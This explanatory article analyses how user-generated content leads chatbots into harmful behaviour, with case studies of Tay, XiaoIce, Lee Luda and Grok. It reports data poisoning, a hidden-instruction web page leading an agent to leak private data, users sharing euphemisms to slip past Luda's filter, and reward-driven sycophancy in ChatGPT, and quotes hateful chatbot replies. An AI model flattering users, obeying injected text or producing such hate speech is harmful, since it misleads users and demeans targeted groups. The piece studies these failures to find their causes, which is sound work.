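# Sources of harmful behaviour in chatbots that learn from user-generated content

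## How user content reaches a chatbot, and what it means to find the source of harm

A chatbot is a program that holds conversations with people in text or speech. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966, picked out key words in a message and answered with phrases Weizenbaum had prepared. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Much of that text is user-generated content, meaning text, images or votes that members of the public contribute to a platform or a chatbot. People keep contributing after a chatbot is released, by talking to it, rating its answers and posting things that it later looks up.

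Some of these chatbots have abused people, spread falsehoods or encouraged users in dangerous ideas. Observers blame the people who provoked the chatbot, or the company that built it. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because user content can enter a chatbot in several ways, which differ in how long the effect lasts and who is exposed to it.

### Four routes

Training text is the writing from which a model first learns to predict language. Developers collect much of it from the open web, including forums and social media, and training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chatbot, each example typically pairs the last few turns of a conversation with the reply that came next. *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence for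 this stage, lists the ways abusive conversations get into such a set. Somebody may plant them in a forum that developers scrape, or publish a doctored dataset for others to download. Both are forms of data poisoning, which means deliberately contributing content so that a model that learns from it or reads it behaves as the contributor wants. Abusive conversations can also get in without an attacker, because forums such as Reddit already contain them. Whatever the model learns stays in its parameters until somebody retrains or replaces the model, and affects everyone who uses it, including people who have never visited the forum.

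Learning after release means updating a chatbot, continuously or in batches, from its conversations with the public. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for deployed models that keep learning this way, although its experiments used a fixed set of conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training a model on users' replies to its answers. A model can often answer better after reading a complaint, and the method trains it to give that better answer without the complaint. The change is again stored in the parameters, so it lasts and reaches all users with the next update. A hostile user (some papers write "troll"), meaning someone who abuses a chatbot or tries to make it misbehave, can therefore supply some of the training data just by chatting.

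A feedback signal is a user's reaction to an answer, such as a thumbs-up, that the developer uses to train the model. The user contributes only a judgement of the model's words. Developers often first train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would rate an answer. The reward model then scores the chatbot's answers, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a process for ChatGPT, in which the relative weights of several reward signals shape the outcome. In April 2025 the company added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with other changes, and the updated model became noticeably more sycophantic, giving users the answers they wanted to hear. The update also affected people who had never voted, until OpenAI withdrew it a few days later.

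Votes can do this whether or not the voter means harm. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that one ordinary user's votes could lastingly change a model for all its users. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a real conversation in which a user praised a model for answers that broke its safety rules, which is feedback a developer would not want to train on.

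The context is everything a model can read when it writes an answer: instructions, the conversation, and any pages the system has fetched. Retrieval means fetching posts or web pages and adding them to the context before the model answers. Content in the context doesn't change the model's parameters, so how long it affects answers depends on where it is stored. A hostile remark in a thread affects only the replies in that thread, but a retrieved post can affect the answer to anyone whose question brings it up, for as long as the post stays online. Chatbots can draw on a large volume of user posts this way. *ShareChat* (2025) collected conversations with Grok, the chatbot of the social network X, in which Grok cited X 40,624 times and Wikipedia 12,507 times.

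Stored memory, the notes a system keeps from earlier conversations, lasts longer than a thread. A system may use these notes only in later conversations with the same account, or share them across all accounts, so that they reach other users. *Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a customer-support agent, Vigil, that adds human analysts' solutions to a shared knowledge base and draws on them for later customers. A wrong or malicious entry would reach those customers in the same way unless some check removed it.

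Content also passes between these routes. A chatbot's public reply becomes context for the next reply, and may appear years later in another model's training text.

### Cause and responsibility

Asking whose fault a harmful output was raises two questions. The causal question is which change, in the model or its surroundings, would have prevented the output. The question of duty is who ought to have prevented it, and who should now pay, apologise or repair the harm. Answering the causal question helps with the question of duty but does not settle it. For example, users may have been necessary for a harmful output that the company should have foreseen.

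OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update distinguishes cause from responsibility. The company wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the model's shift towards flattery. But the company had decided how much weight to give users' votes, and it wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

The law can make the same distinction. Under the European Union's 2024 directive on product liability, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability, though fault by the injured person may. When deciding whether a product is defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it comes from software still within their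 control, including updates. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, with some help from legal presumptions when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Offensive output alone is not grounds for a claim. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the rules cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

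### Three explanations

There are three competing explanations for a chatbot's harmful behaviour. One is that the users and the platform caused it. On this view, hostile users goaded the chatbot or fed it abuse, the platform's design let them do so in large numbers, and the same model would have behaved acceptably with other users. If a model misbehaves in one setting but not in another, that is good evidence for this explanation.

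A rival explanation puts the cause in the model and its developer's choices. Developers choose the training text and decide how much data curation to do, which means selecting, removing or relabelling text before a model learns from it. They decide whether to add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as acceptable or not so that the operator can block or replace the bad ones. They can also set rate limits, which cap how many messages or requests one account may send in a given time. On this view, the public internet will always have hostile users, so a chatbot that fails among them was already faulty before they used it. That conclusion is partly a claim about responsibility. Evidence for this explanation would be a second model that stays civil among the same users.

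Harm can also require both a weakness in the model and people or posts that set it off. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) treat failures as chains of such causes. In one of their examples, an AI agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private information to a third party. The page is a contextual factor, the system's failure to screen its input is a system factor, and an engineer can work on either.

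The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator places in the context before the user's message, is hard to place in this scheme. It arrives by the same channel as user content, so it is easy to mistake for part of the surroundings. Ezell and colleagues class it as part of the system because the developer writes it and it stays the same from one use to the next. Their example is a May 2025 change to Grok's system prompt, after which the chatbot brought up alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

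The developer also chooses the training objective, which is the quantity that training pushes a model to increase. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems that learn to reply directly from example conversations. It points out that researchers usually judged these systems on how human or engaging they seemed, and that none of these measures accounted for harm in the world. When the objective is user approval, the model learns the users' tastes, which blurs the boundary between users and model. Ezell and colleagues accept that the boundary can blur, and advise placing a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy.

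### Swapping the model, then the platform

Researchers can test whether harmful replies come from the model or the platform by changing one at a time. They first put a different model on the same platform, with the same users and posts, and then move the original model to a different platform. They count the harmful replies each time.

Here is an invented example, with the share of replies that are harmful:

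| | Calm platform | Hostile platform |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Model B | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Suppose the scandal concerns model A on the hostile platform, where 2.5% of its replies are harmful. Moving A to the calm platform cuts the rate to 0.5%, an 80% reduction, which suggests that the platform caused most of the harm. But keeping the same users and replacing A with model B also cuts the rate to 0.5%, which by the same reasoning suggests that the model caused most of it. The two reductions add up to 160%, so they can't be read as each factor's share of the harm.

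The hostile platform adds 2.0 percentage points to model A's rate but only 0.1 to model B's. If the effects of model and platform simply added up, A's rate on the hostile platform would be 0.6% (0.5 plus 0.1). The remaining 1.9 points come from the interaction between model A and the hostile platform, and assigning them to either one requires an arbitrary choice.

Epidemiologists face the same problem when several exposures cause one disease. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* notes that the fractions of disease attributable to each exposure may add up to more than 100%. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, make the fractions add up properly by first fixing an order for the effects. In the invented example, the gap between the worst cell and the best is 2.1 points. The platform accounts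 for 2.0 of those points (95%) if it is changed first, but only 0.1 (5%) if the model is changed first. Averaging the two orders attributes half the gap to each, but that split reflects the averaging rule more than any chatbot.

Geneticists had this argument earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heritability* describes a thought experiment in which someone clones a tall student and a short one and swaps their environments to see how much of the difference in height comes from genes. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued in 1974 that the standard statistical method for dividing up variation cannot be used to determine how much genes contribute to it, and much of the later debate starts from his paper. One difficulty is that the same environment may affect different genotypes differently.

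We can still say how much the choice of model matters on a given platform. It hardly matters on the calm platform, but it matters a great deal on the hostile one. Knowing this helps an operator who cannot change the users decide how much care to take in choosing a model.

In *Why So Toxic?*, Si, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2022) ran something close to the test on real models. They gave two chatbots the same comments from 4chan's politics board and several Reddit forums, and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the replies. On the 4chan comments, BlenderBot (small) gave toxic replies 8.4% of the time and TwitterBot 7.0%. On comments from Reddit's "funny" forum the order reversed, with 1.3% for BlenderBot and 2.7% for TwitterBot. Which model is more toxic therefore depends on the forum. However, the comments came from an archive and each got a single reply, so no user could adapt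 to the chatbot or try again.

Comparing small rates takes a lot of data. To detect the difference between model B's 0.4% and 0.5% four times out of five, an ordinary significance test needs roughly 70,000 replies from each platform, while fewer than 600 would be enough for model A. A chatbot that learns after release will also have changed after a month on the hostile platform. An investigator can look for the source of its bad behaviour by moving the changed copy to the calm platform. If the behaviour continues there, and no stored memory was moved with the copy, the users changed the parameters. If it stops, the context was probably responsible.

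### Producing harm and agreeing with it

Chatbots give several types of harmful reply, and the type affects how much harm a study finds. Dinan and colleagues describe an instigator effect, in which a system generates harmful content itself, and a yea-sayer effect, in which it responds badly to harmful content from a user. They also call the first the Tay effect, after the chatbot that Microsoft shut down in March 2016 for producing offensive language, and the second the ELIZA effect, because Weizenbaum's program parroted back what people typed. They add an impostor effect, in which a system gives unsafe advice in situations such as a medical emergency. The reply "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but offensive as an answer to a hateful remark, so anyone who rates replies without the preceding messages will miss the harm.

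The distinction can explain an interaction like the one in the table. Dinan and colleagues cite an estimate that between 5% and 30% of what users say to chatbots is abusive. To continue the invented example, suppose that 5% of messages on the calm platform and 25% on the hostile one are hostile, and that model A's only fault is agreeing with one hostile message in ten. Then 0.5% of its replies are harmful on the calm platform and 2.5% on the hostile one, as in the table, although it responds to any given message the same way on both. This makes model A a yea-sayer. Model B's figures fit a system that replies harmfully to just under 0.9% of hostile messages and just under 0.4% of all others, which would make it mostly a mild instigator.

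An instigator and a yea-sayer need different repairs. Dinan and colleagues report an earlier finding that a model trained on filtered data produced less offensive language but still responded inappropriately to abuse. They conclude that cleaner data may be enough for an instigator, but that a yea-sayer has to recognise what it is answering. *SafetyKit* (2022), a later version of their work, found that the available tools for measuring these effects could estimate the relative safety of different systems but still had several shortcomings.

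### What case reports, field measurements and experiments can establish

A case report, whether from a journalist, a user or the company, can establish that a chatbot produced a certain output and often what came just before. It describes a few replies from one cell of the table, so it gives no rate and nothing to compare them with. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, concede that outsiders seldom know the exact causes, and offer a method for inferring likely ones from public facts. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs and system documentation for investigators, which would at least show what was in the context when the chatbot answered. Even full access may leave the cause uncertain. OpenAI had all its own data, but wrote only that each of several changes "may have played a part".

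Collecting many reports can reveal patterns that a single report cannot, but only if they record causes in the same way, which they do not yet do. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), the European Commission's template begins with an open question about the likely cause and leaves the root cause to a final report, while reporters using the OECD's framework choose between "direct cause" and "contributing factor" at the outset.

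Field measurements count what happens in ordinary use, so they supply the rates that case reports lack. For example, *Asking Grok* (2026) found that 54.4% of the requests X users addressed to Grok in public threads sought context or verification, and that Grok's replies were seen mainly by the person who asked. But people choose which chatbot to use, so a field comparison of two products reflects differences between their users as well as between the models. If provocative users seek out a provocative model, its record will look worse than the model alone would make it.

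Experiments remove that problem because the researcher decides which model receives which messages. They can fill every cell of the table and show that changing one factor altered the output. But they are further from real use, as with the archived comments of Si and colleagues. Audits of finished products fall somewhere in between. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) put the same scripted questions about conspiracy theories to seven chat systems in November 2024, two of which were Grok-2 Mini in its standard and "edgy" settings. Safeguards differed markedly between chatbots and between theories. Since the questions were identical, user input cannot explain the differences between chatbots. Those differences could come from the model, the operator's instructions or any retrieved pages, and an outside audit cannot separate these causes.

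## Tay, XiaoIce and Lee Luda: similar chatbots, different users and data

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and shut it down about 16 hours later because of its racist and sexist tweets. Arguments about whether users or developers are to blame for a chatbot's behaviour often start from this case. XiaoIce, Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China, used related technology but had no scandal on that scale. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot built from private messages, gave hateful replies in the winter of 2020–21, although its developer said that it did not learn directly from its users.

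### Tay's sixteen hours

Microsoft built Tay partly to entertain people and partly as an experiment in getting software to understand how people talk. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how Tay, which had the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24, told jokes, played games and asked people for selfies to comment on. Microsoft advertised that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it, so users had reason to think they could teach it.

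Tay posted about 96,000 tweets before the shutdown, or roughly 100 a minute. If only one tweet in a thousand had been offensive, there would still have been nearly a hundred of them, plenty for the newspapers. The published screenshots therefore can't tell us how often Tay misbehaved. (A week later Microsoft put Tay back online by accident, and withdrew it again after it began tweeting "You are too fast" over and over.)

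The offensive tweets came about in at least three ways. In many of them, Tay was repeating text because a user had asked it to. People on the message boards 4chan and 8chan told one another how to make it do this, and one user got it to repeat a white supremacist slogan. Users wrote the words in these tweets, but Microsoft had released a chatbot that would publish what they dictated. Outsiders do not know whether Microsoft built in the ability to repeat text on request or Tay picked it up.

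Other tweets looked like opinions Tay had learned. It wrote that Hitler was right, and when a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that it "was made up". These tweets did more than repeat a user's words, but they resembled what hostile users were posting. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes Tay as progressing within hours from parroting users to making its own remarks.

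A few of Tay's remarks were unprovoked. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, whom it called the inventor of atheism. The material for that answer must have been in Tay already, either from Microsoft's training data or from other users' messages earlier in the day.

Microsoft never published how Tay learned, so nobody outside the company can say whether its offensive replies came from its conversations with users or from earlier data. People commonly assume that Twitter users taught it. Smerity argues in *TayAndYou* that Tay was toxic before it met the public and may not have learned from its conversations at all. His best evidence is a reply that seemed witty but duplicated a tweet posted a month earlier, before Tay launched. He expects most of Tay's striking replies, clever or offensive,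 to be near copies of old tweets. But he shows only one such pair, which establishes that Tay sometimes copied old tweets but not that its hateful replies came from them.

Evidence that Tay got worse during the day would not settle the matter either. A chatbot could get worse without learning anything from hostile users, simply because more of them arrived and shared what worked. Asking Tay the same innocent questions in the morning and the evening could have shown whether it was learning. Microsoft could still make this comparison from its records if it kept copies of the model. Without that evidence, it remains unknown how much of Tay's harmful output came from copying and how much from learning.

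### Microsoft's explanation

Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised on 25 March in Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability in Tay, and that Microsoft took full responsibility for not having foreseen it. Lee named both the attack and the vulnerability as causes, although people often remember the apology as an attempt to blame the users.

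This account has a good deal of support. Microsoft already had experience with chatbots, as its XiaoIce had been talking to millions of people since 2014. According to Lee, the company had done a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Tay's safe, canned answers on some contentious subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014, confirm that there was some filtering. The hostile users also organised. Participants in an ordinary user study do not swap techniques or compete for the worst screenshot, so a chatbot can pass such a study and still fail when a crowd does both. On this view, Tay would still have been rude without the crowd, but few people would have remembered it.

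But the canned answers also count against Microsoft, because they show that the company knew how to keep Tay off a dangerous subject, and Hitler was an obvious one. Smerity asks why nobody had at least removed discussion of Hitler from the training data, given that a publicity department would not want its human staff tweeting about him. The attack explains the repeated slogans well, but it explains the Gervais reply only if Tay was learning from the attackers as it talked to them, which Microsoft's public account does not establish.

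In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson (2016) partly accepted Microsoft's defence. She wrote that the company "certainly should have known better" because the state of the art was already higher, but she credited it with taking responsibility for the mistake.

### The case against the design

The computer ethicists Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) make the fullest argument that Microsoft should have expected the failure, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*. They define learning software as any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software has fixed code at release, so developers can usually trace an error to the code and correct it. Learning software keeps changing after release, and its developers may not understand why it behaves as it does, so they can't know what it will do among the public. Miller and colleagues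 conclude that such software always has the sort of vulnerability Lee described, and that developers who release it should plan for surprises they can't foresee. In their view, developers remain responsible for a program even when they don't know how it will behave.

They also hold others responsible, quoting their earlier work, which spread responsibility over buyers, deployers and the people who train a system. But they think the developer of learning software has an extra burden of care. They want developers to control the first environment in which the software learns, to be open about what they do not know, and to test and filter more than they would for other software. They also call for regulation, including something like the review boards that universities use for research on human subjects.

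Their most practical criticism is that if people had monitored Tay's output during the first day, the public would have seen none of the offensive tweets, and the attackers would not have known whether they had succeeded. Staff would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared. Tay posted 96,000 tweets, an average of 100 a minute, so nine people spending five seconds on each could have kept up. They would have made mistakes, and busy periods would have needed more staff, but Microsoft could have afforded it for a day. Without an audience, the attackers might also have lost interest, so monitoring could have reduced the provocation as well as the harm.

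Miller and colleagues assume that Tay was learning as it talked. If it was not, as Smerity suspects, their argument from the nature of learning software does not apply to it. This would hardly excuse Microsoft, because the offensive material would then have come from text the company had chosen, or from features such as repetition that it had failed to restrict. Whether Tay learned from its conversations matters more for choosing a remedy than for assigning blame. Cleaner training data would help if a chatbot was already toxic at release, but one that became toxic through its conversations would need protection from its users.

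### Behaviour that users and chatbot produce together

Neff and Nagy think it is a mistake to attribute Tay's behaviour to either the users or the machine alone. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016, and sorted them by theme. Some people saw Tay as a victim, a neutral or naive machine that the ugly side of humanity had corrupted. Others saw it as a threat, a sign that technology was escaping human control. Both views attribute Tay's behaviour to only one side, people in the first and the machine in the second.

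As an alternative, Neff and Nagy propose "symbiotic agency". They extend the psychologist Albert Bandura's idea of proxy agency, which means getting something done through another person, to people who act through a machine. Tay could say little without users' messages, and users needed Tay if they wanted to see their words repeated by an account with Microsoft's name on it. What users tried depended on what they imagined Tay to be. This suggests that the trouble could build up when someone who believes Tay absorbs opinions feeds it an ugly one. Tay repeats it, which looks like proof that the teaching worked, and other people join in. With a susceptible chatbot and willing users, this could happen even if Tay had not learned anything.

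The study provides limited evidence about causes. Neff and Nagy write that they did not set out to explain how or why Tay became antisocial, and tweets about Tay are evidence of what people thought had happened. Yet they end the article by claiming that organised users and the culture of Twitter turned code that had worked well elsewhere "into an embarrassment". That claim depends on the comparison with XiaoIce.

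### XiaoIce as a natural comparison

XiaoIce looks ideal for a natural comparison with Tay, one that uses differences no experimenter created, because both came from Microsoft, they had similar playful personas, and Tay was based on XiaoIce. Microsoft reported about 40 million XiaoIce users in March 2016, while Neff and Nagy give 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations. People told XiaoIce about broken hearts and lost jobs. According to Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, some of the press called it the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. Neff and Nagy write that "the same code" became a racist sociopath when American internet users got hold of it.

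But a good deal differed besides the users:

- People talked to Tay mostly in public threads, while XiaoIce worked mainly on the Chinese services Weibo and WeChat, which Neff and Nagy describe as less public. In a private chat a hostile user has no audience, and nobody else sees an offensive reply unless the user publishes it. Privacy may therefore reduce both the provocation and the share of bad replies that become known.
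- The two chatbots worked in different languages. XiaoIce searches recorded conversations for similar exchanges and ranks the possible answers. The same program searching English conversations would give different answers, so sharing code does not make them the same model.
- Chinese platforms have to remove politically sensitive material, which affects what users post and what a chatbot can learn from them. The standard for a scandal differs too. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent took XiaoIce off its QQ messaging service after a screenshot circulated in which the chatbot said that its Chinese dream was to go to America.
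- Filters do not carry over from one language to another. A list of forbidden Chinese phrases does nothing against English slurs or against the jokes of an American message board, so Microsoft's experience with XiaoIce was of limited use for Tay.
- XiaoIce had been in service since 2014, long enough for its operators to find and repair many faults. Tay had 16 hours. It would be fairer to compare Tay with XiaoIce on its first day, but XiaoIce did not start on Twitter or with Tay's publicity.

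Because nearly everything differed between Tay and XiaoIce, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the users. Twitter's users corrupting a sound chatbot would explain the contrast, but so would Tay having worse data, weaker filters or less time. XiaoIce does show that a chatbot of this general type can serve millions of people for years without a disaster like Tay's. This limits the argument of Miller and colleagues. Learning software may always be vulnerable, but the vulnerability does not always lead to a public failure, so something about the setting must be part of the explanation.

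Zo, the chatbot that Microsoft released in December 2016 to succeed Tay, allows a slightly fairer comparison because it also spoke English to a Western public, but started on Kik, a private messaging app. It sometimes went wrong, as when it told a BuzzFeed News reporter that the Quran was violent, but it stayed in service until 2019. Having English-speaking users was evidently not enough to get a chatbot shut down within a day. However, Microsoft could also learn from Tay's failure, so Zo's longer run can't be attributed to private chat alone.

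### Lee Luda's replies and where they came from

In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda), a Facebook Messenger chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It had more than 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers, as Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*. On 11 January Scatter Lab apologised and suspended the service.

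By then users had published a series of hateful replies from Luda. When someone asked it about lesbians, it said it hated them and that they were "creepy", according to The Korea Times (2021). It called the seats reserved for pregnant women on public transport "disgusting". Buaeri, in *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, also reports that Luda said Black people looked creepy and answered a question about being disabled with "They inevitably have to die" (in translation).

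We know much more about the origin of these replies than about Tay's, because South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated Scatter Lab for misusing personal data. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings. Scatter Lab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 people, who had used two of its other apps to analyse their conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. It had also programmed Luda to answer by selecting from a database of 100 million messages by women in their twenties. In April 2021 the commission fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of privacy law. The commission's description of the database is the best available evidence of where Luda's words came from, although it did not rule on hate speech.

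Users also reported that Luda's answers included real names and bank account numbers. Hostile users could hardly have taught Luda strangers' bank details, so at least some of its replies must have come from the stored messages. Scatter Lab said that it had removed such details, but the commission found that the company had made no effort to delete or encrypt them in the training data.

The woman whose message Luda reused may not have been writing about lesbians. A message such as "I really hate that, it gives me goosebumps" might have been about an insect, and it becomes hateful when a program selects it as the answer to a question about a minority. We can't tell from the published replies how many arose in this way and how many were already prejudiced when written. In either case, the people who wrote them were chatting to partners and friends, not trying to provoke or train a chatbot.

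### What Luda's users did

Users did provoke Luda, most clearly into sexual talk. Scatter Lab had blocked certain words, so people on internet forums shared euphemisms that got past the block and published guides to making Luda a "sex slave". The chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, said he had expected this and that a keyword filter could never stop every inappropriate conversation, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021).

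It is disputed whether users also taught Luda to produce hate speech. One report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, states that they did so through a personalisation feature that let them train the chatbot. Kim denied that Luda was a second Tay. He told the public that Luda would not immediately learn from users' conversations, and that the company would first add signals about what was acceptable. Kim had an interest in reassuring people, but his statement also gave up the excuse that users had taught Luda its prejudices. The commission's account of the reply database supports his statement.

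The two versions may be partly compatible. Scatter Lab said that Luda chose the best response for the context, so a user could steer it over several turns towards the message he wanted. This would feel like training to him, but it would not change what Luda said to anyone else unless the company later used the conversation as data.

Leading questions would have the same effect. In *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*, Choi describes a screenshot in which the user asks Luda why it dislikes lesbians. The question assumes the dislike, and Luda goes along with it, which makes it what Dinan and colleagues call a yea-sayer, at least in this exchange.

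However, Luda sometimes produced controversial content without being provoked. *Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) analysed 639 conversations that users had posted as screenshots on a Korean forum between 1 and 8 January 2021, and classified each by what the user seemed to be trying to do. About 49% showed no sign of testing Luda. In 8.5% the user was testing its response to hate speech or sexual harassment, and in another 11.3% the user was trying to draw out its views on social issues. In some conversations about hate speech or social issues, the user had neither aim. Luda brought up the controversial content first, and the astonished users told the forum.

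These figures describe what people chose to post on one forum, so they are not rates for Luda's 70 million conversations. Cho and colleagues stopped collecting data when trolls began to arrive on the forum, which leaves out the most hostile period. This cutoff is useful for the question of cause, since Luda was already producing such replies before the trolls arrived. Judging a stranger's purpose from a screenshot is difficult, and the annotators agreed only moderately (0.60, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

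Luda's case suggests that a chatbot can make hateful remarks without hostile users teaching it to. Luda's words came from private messages between people who meant no harm to any chatbot, and the selection program then used them in the wrong context. Turning off live learning would therefore not have fully fixed Tay either, even if Tay did learn from Twitter. Users played a much larger part in Luda's sexual conversations, because many of them deliberately tried to get around a filter.

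Lee Jae-woong, the founder of the Korean internet company Daum, argued at the time that Scatter Lab was more at fault than abusive users, because it should have filtered out discrimination from the start and corrected any bias in its data. Scatter Lab replied in its apology that it had filtered hateful expressions whenever it found them during testing. But a remark about an insect can be harmless on its own and hateful as the answer to certain questions, so neither a list of forbidden words nor a careful reading of the 100 million messages one at a time would catch it.

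## Grok on X: competing explanations of the same failures

When a user tags Grok in a thread on the social network X, the chatbot reads the other posts in the thread as well as the question. In 2025 the AI company xAI, which Elon Musk controlled, owned both Grok and X, so one company chose the model, its instructions and the platform's rules. Yet when Grok began praising Hitler that July, xAI and Musk gave four explanations within a few days, each about a different part of the system.

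### The replies of 8 July 2025

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that the company changed Grok's published system prompt over the same weekend. xAI added instructions to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". A separate software update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July.

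Grok's best-known replies concerned an X account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, which had called children killed in a Texas flood "future fascists". According to Maginative (2025), the exchange began when a user asked Grok to identify the person in a screenshot. Grok named Steinberg and added an antisemitic catchphrase about her surname. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok replied that people with such surnames kept turning up in "extreme leftist activism". One user then asked which 20th-century historical figure would be best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question". It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a version of Hitler in the video game Wolfenstein 3D.

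xAI's staff noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July but left Grok running until 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the update and roughly as long as Tay had lasted. That evening Grok's account announced that the company had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", according to Burke (2025), in *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal*. This suggests that xAI had no effective check on Grok's replies before they went out. The company has not said how many of that day's replies were hateful, so, as with Tay, the screenshots give no rate.

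### Four explanations from one company

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. He was blaming the model's disposition and, by implication, the users who took advantage of it.

xAI's apology, posted overnight on 11–12 July, blamed the company's own software. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces most of it. The update of 7 July had added a set of old instructions to what the model read, and these made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. xAI listed eleven instructions and blamed three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post in its response, and the last to reply "just like a human" and keep the reply engaging. The company said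 it had found these lines through ablations, which means removing one component at a time and running the system again to see what changes.

Later on 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours on the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large general model that a product is built on, and the "garbage" coming into it is training text.

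| Explanation | Part of the system it blames | Evidence published |
|---|---|---|
| Code change (xAI) | The software that assembles the context | Times of the update and the shutdown |
| Old instructions (xAI) | Standing instructions to the model | Wording of the instructions, but no test results |
| "Too compliant" (Musk) | The model's readiness to go along with users | None |
| "Garbage" (Musk) | The training text | None |

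The code change and the old instructions are one explanation, because the update caused the harm by adding the instructions. This explanation has the best support. xAI said that it deleted the instructions, simulated the threads that had set off the bad replies, and found that the problem was gone. If so, the same model responded acceptably to the same hostile posts without the instructions. But xAI published no replies or counts from the tests, so readers cannot check its claim.

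In its apology, xAI also stated that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. This is true in the sense that nobody altered the model on 7 July, but the model may still have contributed. An ablation keeps the model fixed, so it can't show whether a different model would have praised Hitler under the same instructions. xAI pointed out that no other service using its Grok models was affected, but those services had neither the added instructions nor X's threads. The missing experiment is to give another company's model the same instructions and threads. Outsiders could run a rough version, since the instructions are public and many of the exchanges survive in screenshots.

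Musk's explanation that Grok was "too compliant" fits the answer about Hitler, where the user's question assumed that there was a problem to deal with, but not the remark about Steinberg's surname, where the user had only asked who was in the picture. Engadget also notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. In Dinan and colleagues' terms, Grok was both a yea-sayer and an instigator that day, and Musk's explanation covers only the yea-saying.

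It is less clear what Musk meant by "garbage". He was complaining that it was hard to keep Grok from sounding either too left-wing or like MechaHitler, and the next day he wrote that the internet contained far more left-wing than right-wing writing. By then xAI had replaced Grok 3, the model behind the July replies, with Grok 4, so he may not have been explaining what happened on 8 July. Still, training text probably played some part. Grok must have got the catchphrase and the video-game name either from training or from the threads it was reading. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that xAI had trained Grok partly on X posts, which can be full of misinformation.

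In June, Musk asked X users to post "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements for use in training. Czopek found many falsehoods among the replies, including claims that second-hand smoke is not real and that COVID-19 vaccines caused millions of unexplained deaths. No public evidence shows that xAI trained any model on these replies, and Grok 3 was already in use when Musk asked for them.

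All four explanations can be true together. Training text could have supplied the material, and a compliant model could have been prone to reproducing it. The old instructions then encouraged the model to do so, and the code change explains why it happened on that date. The explanations conflict only if "independent of the underlying language model" means that the model did not contribute to the failures. Deleting the instructions was the quickest repair, but it would leave any weakness in the model in place, and another badly chosen sentence could expose it. Mahadevan said that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond.

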